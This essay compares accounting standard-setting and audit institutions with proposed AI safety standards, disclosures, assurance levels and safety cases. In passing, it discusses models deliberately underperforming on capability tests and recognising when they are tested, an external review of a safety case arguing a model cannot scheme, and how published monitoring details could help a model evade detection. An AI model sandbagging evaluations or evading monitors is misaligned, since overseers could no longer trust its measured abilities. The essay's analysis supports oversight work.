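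This structure could make Anthropic safer, because shareholders with real power might demand faster releases, like the shareholders who would rather not pay for the $200 million safeguard. But safety would then depend on the founders and trustees rather than on market discipline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

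Investors can still sell, and a lower share price would matter if Anthropic needed more money. It may well need more, since Mowshowitz puts its cash before the listing at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing, probably until next year. Until it lists, OpenAI doesn't have to file a public company's regular reports.

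### When the full report is too dangerous to publish

A safety report can put people in danger, whereas a company's published revenue may help a competitor but rarely endangers anyone. If testers find a way to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the prompts and answers are the best evidence of the problem, but they are also instructions for repeating it. A detailed account of how a developer monitors its models could help an attacker, or a future model trained on the text, avoid being caught.

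California's law lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A standard-setter could go further and use tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different amounts of detail:

| Reader | What they might see about a virology test |
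|---|---|
| Anyone | The purpose, method, number of attempts, range of scores and a description of what is missing |
| Approved researchers, auditors and insurers | Harmless sample questions, grading rules and results for each type of task |
| Regulators and testers with security clearance | Every question, answer and successful attack |

Computer security has a simpler version of this. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, which should give the maker time to repair it. That works because a flaw is mostly harmless once it's repaired. But knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous, so some safety findings might never reach the top row of the table.

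The main drawback of limiting who can read a safety disclosure is that fewer people can catch mistakes in it. Suppose each reader has a 2% chance of spotting a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reader spots it is 98% with 200 readers, but under 10% with five. Five experts with full access might each have a 20% chance, which would raise the chance that at least one spots it to 67%. A small group of good readers can therefore make up for some of the lost scrutiny, but only if they don't all tend to miss the same errors.

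Supervisors also have to act on what they find. American bank supervisors keep many of their findings secret, partly so that a bad rating doesn't start a run on a bank. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Depositors and investors couldn't see those warnings, and supervisors hadn't forced the bank to fix the problems in time.

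Developers also have an incentive to call embarrassing findings dangerous. Anthropic had a plausible reason to redact the evidence that METR found most informative about its research, but outsiders can't tell whether a redaction is justified or just convenient. An independent reviewer could decide what to redact instead, under rules that set an expiry date for each redaction where possible. The reviewer could also publish how many findings remain secret and whether any of them contradict the public summary. Readers who can't see the virology answers would at least know whether someone without a stake in the company had read them and agreed with its conclusion.

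## Who could write the rules and stay independent of the AI companies?

Reviewers with no stake in the company are easier to find in accounting than in AI. The United States has several thousand listed companies and more than 600,000 licensed accountants. A state board can take away an accountant's licence for misconduct, and an accountant who falls out with one employer can find another.

The few companies that build frontier models employ many of the people who know how to test them. Nguyen and colleagues call this talent the scarcest resource for a new oversight body. The companies also decide who else may test their models, and outsiders usually get access to only one release at a time.

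### What small numbers change

An auditor has power over a listed company because the law requires the company to publish audited accounts. Wirecard, for example, filed for insolvency a week after it admitted that EY couldn't verify its cash. If an AI evaluator refuses to endorse a model, in most cases the developer can release it anyway and hire someone else next time. An accounting firm with 50 clients can also more easily afford to lose one than an evaluator with five possible clients can.

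A standard-setter for AI would have the same problem, because it would depend on so few companies. If one of five frontier developers left a voluntary scheme, the scheme might no longer cover the best model in the world. FASB is less vulnerable to one listed company's objection to a rule, since thousands of others still follow the rule.

Having so few companies also makes their figures harder to compare. A software company that records revenue unusually early stands out among 200, but five AI developers are too few to show whether a low danger score reflects a safer model, an easier test or less careful testers. Even an average can reveal confidential scores, because if a regulator publishes the average for two companies, each can work out the other's score.

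One advantage of having only a few companies is that they can agree quickly. A standard-setter could try a draft on every developer within a month, whereas the boards that rewrote the lease rules had to read 1,729 letters. But competitors who make agreements risk breaking antitrust law, especially if they agree to slow down. Hassabis says his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law didn't stop the New York Stock Exchange from fixing brokers' commissions, because the SEC supervised the exchange. A private AI body without a government supervisor would have a weaker claim to that protection.

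FASB's board members serve full-time and must cut their ties with former employers. An AI standards body could copy this rule, but it would have far fewer people to choose from. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning such a body, and the journalist 李 summarises a report on its possible scientific advisers in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. They included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Both used to work at OpenAI. The planners hadn't yet approached everyone on the list, but appointing either would take someone from the small group of people able to check the new body's work.

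Shutting out people with industry experience has drawbacks too. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months.

### A fee that companies can't withhold

FASB used to rely on voluntary contributions from companies and accounting firms, along with sales of its publications. A donor could stop giving if it disliked a rule, or hope for something in return. In February 2001 David Duncan, who led Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, wrote an email about a request for Enron to give $500,000 over five years to the new international accounting board. Enron never paid, but Duncan said one of its executives wanted to know whether the money would bring any access to the rule-making process.

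The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced FASB's donations with a compulsory fee on public companies, scaled to their market value, so a company that dislikes a draft rule still has to pay. The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board ("FASB") Accounting Support Fee* (2025) explains that section 109 of the act allows the fee to cover a standard-setter's whole budget. CFO Dive reports that FASB's fee for 2026 is 11% below the previous year's $32.8 million, or about $29 million of a $55.3 million budget. Spread over 4,000 companies, that would average about $7,300 each.

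The fee protects FASB from companies, but it gives the government some leverage. The SEC has power over the PCAOB's budget and fee, and for 2026 it cut the budget by 9.4% and the fee by 18.4%. CFO Dive reports that some observers saw the cuts as an attempt to limit the PCAOB's enforcement work.

The international board cannot tax companies. Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026) reports that the board's parent, the IFRS Foundation, made a surplus of £1.7 million in 2025 after aggressive cost cutting, but conceded that it needs a new funding model. A global AI standard-setter that relied on voluntary contributions could face the same problem.

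### When Congress leaned on FASB

Companies that can't cut off a standard-setter's funding can still complain to politicians. FASB has backed down under this kind of pressure at least twice.

In the early 1990s the dispute was about stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed when the options are granted. Suppose the software company's shares trade at $20. It grants its staff options to buy 1 million shares at that price, and a standard formula values each option at $7, so the staff have received something worth $7 million. Under the rule at the time, the company would have reported no expense, because an option to buy a $20 share for $20 would be worth nothing if used that day.

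In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the value of options from their profits. If the software company spread the $7 million over four years, it would deduct $1.75 million a year from earnings of $8 million. Technology companies, which paid many of their staff in options, fought the proposal, and so did the big accounting firms. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop the proposal. Senator Joseph Lieberman also introduced a bill that would have required SEC approval for every new accounting standard.

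FASB gave way that December. Its final rule, in October 1995, recommended the deduction but let companies disclose the figure in a note instead, and nearly all did. By early 2002 only two companies in the S&P 500 index, Boeing and Winn-Dixie, were deducting the cost. Arthur Levitt, the SEC chair who had urged FASB to retreat, later called doing so his biggest mistake in the job. FASB made the deduction compulsory in December 2004, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals had changed the politics. Even after those scandals, the House of Representatives had voted 312 to 111 that July to weaken the rule, but the Senate never took up the bill.

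The 2009 dispute was over fair value accounting, which forced banks to report huge losses on mortgage bonds during the financial crisis. At a hearing on March 12, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chair, Robert Herz, that Congress would change the rules if FASB didn't do so within weeks. FASB published proposals days later, gave the public about two weeks to comment and voted on April 2.

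One change gave companies more room to disregard prices from distressed sales and use their own estimates. Another reduced the losses that banks had to deduct from profit on bonds they didn't intend to sell and probably wouldn't have to. Suppose a bank paid $100 million for such a bond, the market price fell to $60 million, and the bank expected borrowers' defaults to cost it $10 million. Under the old rule, once the bank judged the fall to be more than temporary, it deducted the full $40 million from its profit. Under the new rule, it deducted $10 million, and the other $30 million reduced its equity but not its profit. Two of FASB's five board members dissented.

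The banks had a reasonable argument, since prices in a panic can be a poor guide to what a bond will eventually pay. The SEC had recommended in December 2008 that FASB reconsider how companies report such losses, though it opposed suspending fair-value accounting. But the threat from Congress did much to speed up the change. By then its compulsory fee had funded FASB for years, so secure funding alone doesn't make a standard-setter independent.

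### Andersen's best client

Auditors face a more direct conflict, because the companies they audit also pay them. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who challenged Enron's accounts put both sums at risk. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it.

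Andersen had worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, and Enron accounted for well under 1% of it. Judging by revenue alone, the firm could easily afford to lose Enron, but the Houston partners who ran the audit depended on it much more. If an AI evaluator had only a few possible clients, the whole firm would be in the same position as those partners.

Sarbanes-Oxley banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring the auditor, though the company still pays. Andersen's collapse left only four firms able to audit the largest companies, so accounting, too, depends on a small number of firms. When prosecutors pursued KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005, they settled instead of indicting the firm, and many observers thought they were afraid of reducing the four to three.

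### Three plans for AI

On July 14, 2026, Hassabis proposed a federally overseen body like FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and most of its money would come from industry. It would write the tests and run them on new models with federal agencies and national laboratories, so it would combine FASB's job with FINRA's. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

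The idea had a lot of support at first. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and several other technology executives. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the idea thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who usually opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a version under the SEC's oversight.

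That version stalled. According to 李, the White House had drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new oversight, and officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. This was quicker than the campaign against expensing stock options, and unlike in that case, no draft had been published.

By September 15, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier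 AI.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes FINRA as the model for the proposed authority too, but the authority's reported tasks are closer to those of FASB and the PCAOB. It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its planners haven't settled whether it would run tests itself or how it would share that work with CAISI. They also haven't said what it could do to a developer that broke its rules.

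李 reports that the planners don't expect to cover Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although the body would set the criteria for whose models need assessing. Some people in the industry worry that the body could become a barrier to competitors. The worry is reasonable, because three companies that write the entry requirements for their own market can set them at a level that suits themselves. Safety could also suffer if the first standards only describe what the founders already do.

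The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (now the official term for AI) followed on September 29. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. Public companies arrange their financial controls in much the same way. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it allows that laws may follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start".

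The companies have since agreed on dates with a White House task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chair of the SEC. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
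| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The deadline for hiring an auditor is therefore a month before both the deadline for having standards that the auditor can check and the target date for a meeting of the committee that will oversee the auditor. The standards will also be the company's own, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

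The accord also doesn't establish who is qualified to do the audits, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but her criticism is hard to dispute. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She notes that a firm might even examine controls it had helped design. Andersen did something similar at Enron, where it did internal audit work as well as the external audit, and American law now forbids that combination for public companies.

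### Voluntary for how long?

Kahn quotes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who understood the practical reasons for starting with a voluntary system but said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one. Bengio also wanted independent audits to check whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis intends his tests to become compulsory, and there is a good reason to wait. A flawed voluntary test does limited damage, whereas one written into law could block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. But his plan gives no date for the change and doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough. If the developers have a say, those that expect to fail can keep finding faults in the tests.

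In finance, self-regulation had the threat of government action behind it. William Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted the industry to police itself while the government kept a loaded shotgun "behind the door". Today a brokerage generally can't deal with the public unless it joins FINRA, and the SEC can overrule FINRA's decisions. The accord refers to possible future laws, but that is a much weaker threat, particularly since Trump has resisted calls for new AI safety rules, according to Mascellino.

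Even with a threat behind it, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA can also label a high-risk firm "restricted", but SLCG Economic Consulting found that it didn't use the label once in the first year, although at least 13 firms seemed to deserve it. That is a poor start, even though a regulator may have good reasons to start slowly and SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms that bring securities cases.

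FINRA has tried to limit its conflicts of interest. Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on its board. FINRA (2026) says that it spends fines only on specific purposes, such as investor education, and only with the board's approval, so its staff can't raise their own salaries by fining more firms. Nguyen and colleagues think a public majority isn't enough, because public members may acquire industry ties over time. FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, so it can expel one without losing much of its income, but an AI version with six members could lose a sixth or more by doing the same.

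### Whose money?

Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting the work into three separately funded parts. Money from outside the industry would fund the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. This arrangement is meant to keep developers from influencing the definitions they will have to meet. Nguyen and colleagues cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Banks paid these agencies to rate the mortgage bonds they were selling, and a bank that expected a rating it disliked could go to another agency. Many bonds with the highest rating collapsed in the financial crisis.

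Hassabis argues that an AI body would need substantial industry money to attract first-rate staff and buy enough computing power. A rough estimate supports him. Suppose the body employs 100 testers at $600,000 a year each, which may not match what the leading developers pay, and rents 1,000 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each. The staff would cost $60 million a year and the chips about $17.5 million, so those two items alone would exceed FASB's budget. Five developers could split the bill for $15.5 million each, a small sum for companies with billions in revenue.

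Governments can pay too. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI, which has tested leading models since. But public budgets depend on politics, and according to 李, some of those planning the Standards Authority doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with frontier testing.

Writing definitions is much cheaper than testing models, so a government or a few foundations could pay for the specifications, and industry could pay for the chips needed for testing. A strict ban on industry money for rule-writing would rule out even FASB, which gets part of its funding from fees on the companies that follow its rules. Those fees are mandatory, which protects FASB's independence. Congress could put a similar levy on large AI developers, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and let a regulator collect it.

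A levy wouldn't give testers access to the models, though. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. But the contract would expire, and a developer that disliked the results could decline to renew it. A law could make access a permanent condition of doing business, but Congress would have to pass it over the objections of companies that have already helped to stall an executive order.

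## Which features of accounting standard-setting carry over?

A standard-setter with secure funding and access to the models would still have to decide which of accounting's methods to copy. Here are thirteen candidates, with a verdict on each.

| Feature of accounting | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public drafts and published reasons | Carries over | Outsiders can find faults in a rule without access to a model |
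| Separate rule-writer, preparer, examiner and enforcer | Carries over | No developer should set its own test and mark it |
| Signed assertions by management | Carries over | A signature ties a named person to a specific claim |
| Audits of internal controls | Carries over | An auditor can test a safeguard without measuring the danger behind it |
| Duty to correct past reports | Carries over | A developer can withdraw a claim that new evidence contradicts |
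| Materiality | Carries over if changed | It has to count harm to outsiders |
| Comparability | Carries over if changed | Developers can share tests and settings, but not a common unit |
| Graded evidence | Carries over if changed | The grade has to cover whether the test measures the danger |
| The auditor's opinion | Carries over if changed | It needs a stated level of assurance and an expiry date |
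| A single bottom line | Does not carry over | No market price converts one danger into another |
| Books that must balance | Does not carry over | A safety claim doesn't have to equal any other figure |
| Discipline by share price | Does not carry over | Shareholders bear only part of the harm |
| Rule cycles that last years | Does not carry over | Tests can go out of date in months |

The first five are mostly ways of organising people, so they don't depend on what the people are measuring. For example, FASB publishes a "basis for conclusions" with each standard, explaining the board's choices, the alternatives it rejected and why any members dissented. An AI standard-setter could do the same for a hacking threshold while keeping the test questions secret, so that a developer who disagreed with the threshold would know which argument to dispute.

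### Signed claims

Since 2002 the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company have had to sign a statement with each annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have read the report, that as far as they know it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they have told the auditor about any serious weakness in the company's controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false statement can go to prison.

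Auditors also break each figure into smaller assertions that they can test one at a time. When the software company reports $3 million of revenue, its managers are asserting that the sale took place, that the accounts leave nothing out, that the amount is right and that the notes describe it properly. A developer's report that its model completed 12 of 200 dangerous tasks breaks up in much the same way:

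| Assertion | What the developer's managers would sign |
|---|---|
| Occurrence | Testers ran these 200 tasks on the version that customers will use |
| Completeness | The report covers every run, including runs on earlier versions |
| Valuation | Graders followed the published rules, and 12 is the right count |
| Presentation | The report states the settings, the number of attempts and which safeguards were on |

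The signature is probably most needed to vouch for completeness, because an outsider can't easily spot a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, would have developers disclose unreported tests of earlier versions and any legal or strategic reasons for not publishing results. Technical proof is still some way off. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined three vendors whose products generate evaluation reports and found that none cryptographically signs the results, so readers have to trust whoever ran the test.

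Executives who certify false accounts aren't always convicted. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in its accounting fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The head of an AI company could likewise claim not to have known what the safety team left out. Still, an executive who has to sign has a reason to question the safety team beforehand. In accounting, many companies now also make junior managers sign for their own part of the accounts.

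### Auditing the alarm

Managers of American public companies must also assess their internal controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives a separate opinion on those controls. Managers must report a "material weakness" if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error. A company can have a material weakness even when every figure in its accounts is correct.

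That is useful for AI, where an auditor may find a broken safeguard long before it leads to harm. Suppose an auditor had sent Anthropic's models a harmless dummy request about biological weapons every week, through every route into the model, including the one contractors used, and checked that the filter blocked the request and the log recorded it. The auditor would probably have found the failure, which lasted 11 months, within days, and nobody would have needed to know how dangerous the model was.

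*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how an outsider could turn a developer's framework into a list of controls to check one by one. If the framework promises to protect the model from theft, for instance, the list might require that two people approve each copy and that a log record who made it. The paper distinguishes a review of compliance, which checks whether the company follows its framework, from a review of adequacy, which checks whether the framework is good enough. An audit of controls mainly covers compliance, so it can establish that the controls work but not that the developer set the right thresholds for them.

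Outside review also creates security risks, because a reviewer who sees how a developer protects its models holds information worth stealing. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020 that involved outside firms.

Audit findings about controls last longer than findings about models. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new ways to attack it. They judge that findings about access controls and monitoring last longer, and that findings about who can stop a release last longest. They cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. An annual audit of a model would therefore miss two or three of its successors, while an annual audit of the release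 procedure might cover them all.

Developers already correct some reports voluntarily. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra includes a dated list of later changes. On September 22, for example, the company noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions. If such corrections were compulsory, developers would also have to say whether any earlier conclusion was wrong, since readers could easily mistake a correction for a routine update.

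### The same test, reported the same way

Even without a common unit, readers can compare two models on one test if the developers ran it the same way and said so. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing AI has to an accounting-style disclosure rule for this. It is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers the danger the test is relevant to, the scores that would rule that danger in or out, the grading, the elicitation, the number of runs and the performance of human experts. Developers can leave out sensitive details if they show them to an independent third party and publish that party's statement.

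Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of the elicitation or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

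A missing detail can change how readers interpret a test result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But it had used a version where the model picks one correct answer from a list. When the test's makers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had both models pick out *all* the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had said which version it used, but not how that choice might affect the scores. However, SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.

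Reed and colleagues examined only three reports, and their impression was that reporting was becoming more detailed. The bigger limitation is that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the test. In accounting terms, it has rules for the notes to the accounts but none for measuring revenue. A developer could satisfy every criterion while reporting a test that measures nothing important.

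STREAM would still be a good starting point for a standard-setter, because developers could adopt it without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests. Work on related gaps includes IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, which offers a single format for reporting the risks of models that developers use in-house. The format is designed to satisfy three sets of rules, including the European Union's code of practice.

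### How hard did the auditor look?

Accountants already offer more than one level of assurance. In an annual audit, the auditor says that the accounts are fair. In a lighter review of quarterly accounts, the auditor says only that nothing came up to suggest they need major changes. The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose extend this scale in both directions of effort, from a few weeks of tests to something like the inspection of an arms treaty:

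| Level | Time and access | What auditors could catch | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that differs from the paperwork | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, training logs, staff interviews | Carelessness and cherry-picked results | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
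| 3 | Several years; full access to every model, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

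Level 1 resembles the lighter review because its typical conclusion is that the auditor found no evidence of a problem. METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment claims seems to fall short even of that, because METR didn't test the models as part of the review.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. For level 3, auditors would need reliable accounts of how a developer uses all its computing power. For level 4, they would also need logs that nobody can alter unnoticed and ways to check that the chips report accurately. Engineers have built parts of such a system, but not one that an auditor could install at a frontier developer.

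The price shouldn't be an obstacle, as Enron's audit alone cost $25 million in 2000. A more serious problem is that the levels describe how hard the auditor looked for errors and deception, not how good the developer's test is. A level 4 audit would leave the reader almost certain that the developer ran its virology test honestly, even if the test is a poor guide to who could make a weapon. The opinion therefore has to come with a separate grade for the test.

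Auditors can also reach a correct conclusion about the wrong model. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor finds that the flagship product is well controlled but never sees a riskier model that staff use internally. An auditor could easily make this mistake at level 1. An auditor's opinion should list the models it doesn't cover.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that "the model is below our threshold for dangerous cyber capability". Real cards contain similar claims. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for cyber capability but not its critical level.

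OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the company's top threshold in more detail. A model is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. This definition is much better than most, but OpenAI still decides how many systems are "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be. In August, after a few days of tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. When it released the model on September 3, it confirmed that Astra had, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A standard should allow "cannot rule out" as a finding, because otherwise developers will tend to report such models as below the threshold.

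Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how to break a cyber claim into parts: who might attack whom, which tasks stand in for the attack, how testers ran them, what happened and why the conclusion might be wrong. With those parts and some fictional figures, the developer's sentence might become:

| Part | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Assertion | With its safeguards off and $1,000 of computing per target, version 4.1, working alone, can find and exploit an unknown flaw in fewer than 10% of well-protected systems. The standard sets the 10%. The chief executive and the head of safety have signed. |
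| Tests | 100 fully updated copies of widely used business software, which an outside body chose and kept secret. Professional hackers spent 40 hours each on 25 of them and broke into 8. |
| Elicitation | Testers trained a copy of the model on hacking tasks, gave it standard security tools and let it try each target 20 times at its highest effort. It had broken into 1 target after one attempt, 3 after ten and still 3 after twenty. |
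| Uncertainty | 3 of 100, with a 95% range of 0.6% to 8.5%. The range covers only luck in the choice of targets. |
| Quality of evidence | Strong for the count, which an auditor can check against the transcripts. Moderate for the realism of the targets, which rests on expert judgement. Weak on whether the model tried its hardest. |
| Who checked it | An outside firm, at assurance level 2, reran 20 targets and got the same results. It confirmed that customers use the version it tested. The developer paid in advance and could not edit the firm's report. |
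| When it lapses | On March 1, 2027, or sooner if the developer retrains the model, gives it new tools or lets people download it. |
| What would overturn it | Two more breaches in a rerun, evidence that the model held back, or an outside team that breaks into 10% of fresh targets on the same budget. |

Under this standard, the whole range has to be below 10%. With four breaches, the range would reach 9.9% and the claim would just hold. With five, it would reach 11.3%, and the developer would have to state that it could not rule out dangerous capability. This also gives materiality a workable definition, since an omission is material if it could change the verdict and therefore the required safeguards. Leaving out one breach would be an error, but it would take two to make the error material.

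The reader now knows that the model broke into three well-protected systems, which the original sentence didn't make clear. Computing for the whole test cost $100,000, or about $33,000 per breach, which a bank's security team can compare with what a thief could steal. The success rate stopped rising after ten attempts, so a few more probably wouldn't have changed the result. Human hackers succeeded 32% of the time, which suggests that the targets weren't impossible to breach.

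The reader still doesn't know what a criminal with $50,000 to spend on each target could do. The test also doesn't cover a person working with the model. Goemans and colleagues would treat that as a separate claim, about whether the model could raise someone with no hacking skills to the level of an apprentice. The 10% threshold is a committee's choice, since the danger does not change abruptly between 9% and 11%.

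It is hardest to establish whether the model held back. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming, and proposed further training to bring out hidden abilities. That judgement is less safe now because models often recognise tests. If the standard copied the fair value rule and graded the whole claim by its weakest important part, this claim would rate as weak, and the reader would learn less than from separate grades for each part.

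Some of the checking in this example already happens. SecureBio has published its own reports on models it tested before release, independently of their developers, and follows a standard that an association of AI evaluators wrote. No evaluator can supply the 10%, though, because no standard-setter exists to choose it.

### Assume the safeguards fail

Other fields have had to judge dangers that nobody could put a monetary value on. The US Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities are based on what would happen if nothing held back a release of the material inside. An accident at a Category 1 facility could seriously harm people outside the site. At Category 2, the serious effects would stay within the site, and at Category 3 they would stay close to the accident. The operator must then match its safety work to the hazard.

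AI developers could work in the same order, first testing the model with its safeguards off and then deciding which safeguards are enough. This would stop a developer from citing a good filter as proof that the model behind it was never dangerous. Some developers are also adding levels to their scales. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" to a framework that had relied on critical capability levels.

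The weak point is the inventory. An inspector can measure how much plutonium a building holds, and that amount won't grow overnight, but a model's measured ability can rise without any change to the model if someone outside the company writes better software for it to use.

AI developers already use a method from computer security, adversarial testing, which they call red teaming. Safes are tested in a similar way, with the results measured in minutes. A safe with a TL-30 rating has withstood 30 minutes of expert attack with common tools. An AI standard could require developers to publish how many hours a team of stated skill and budget needed to get past a filter. Unlike a refusal rate, that figure reflects how much effort an attacker would need.

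But each safe takes time to crack, while a novice could copy a working prompt posted online and get past a filter in two minutes, even one that had resisted experts for 200 hours. Attackers' tools also improve quickly, so a rating in hours would need a date, and the developer would have to withdraw it when a working attack became public.

### Arguments with the weak links marked

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Accountants rarely need such an argument for a simple sale, because the revenue standard already specifies how to get from the contract to the $3 million in revenue. AI developers have no equivalent standard for getting from a test score to a conclusion about harm, so they have to spell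 out each step and say where it might fail.

In a published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these, so Google DeepMind concluded that it could not cause such harm.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this argument for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that they found serious problems that an audit of the test scores would not have caught. Google hadn't defined "severe harm" or said how long the case would stay valid. The reviewers also doubted the argument's first step, because software can cause serious harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company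 CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in under an hour.

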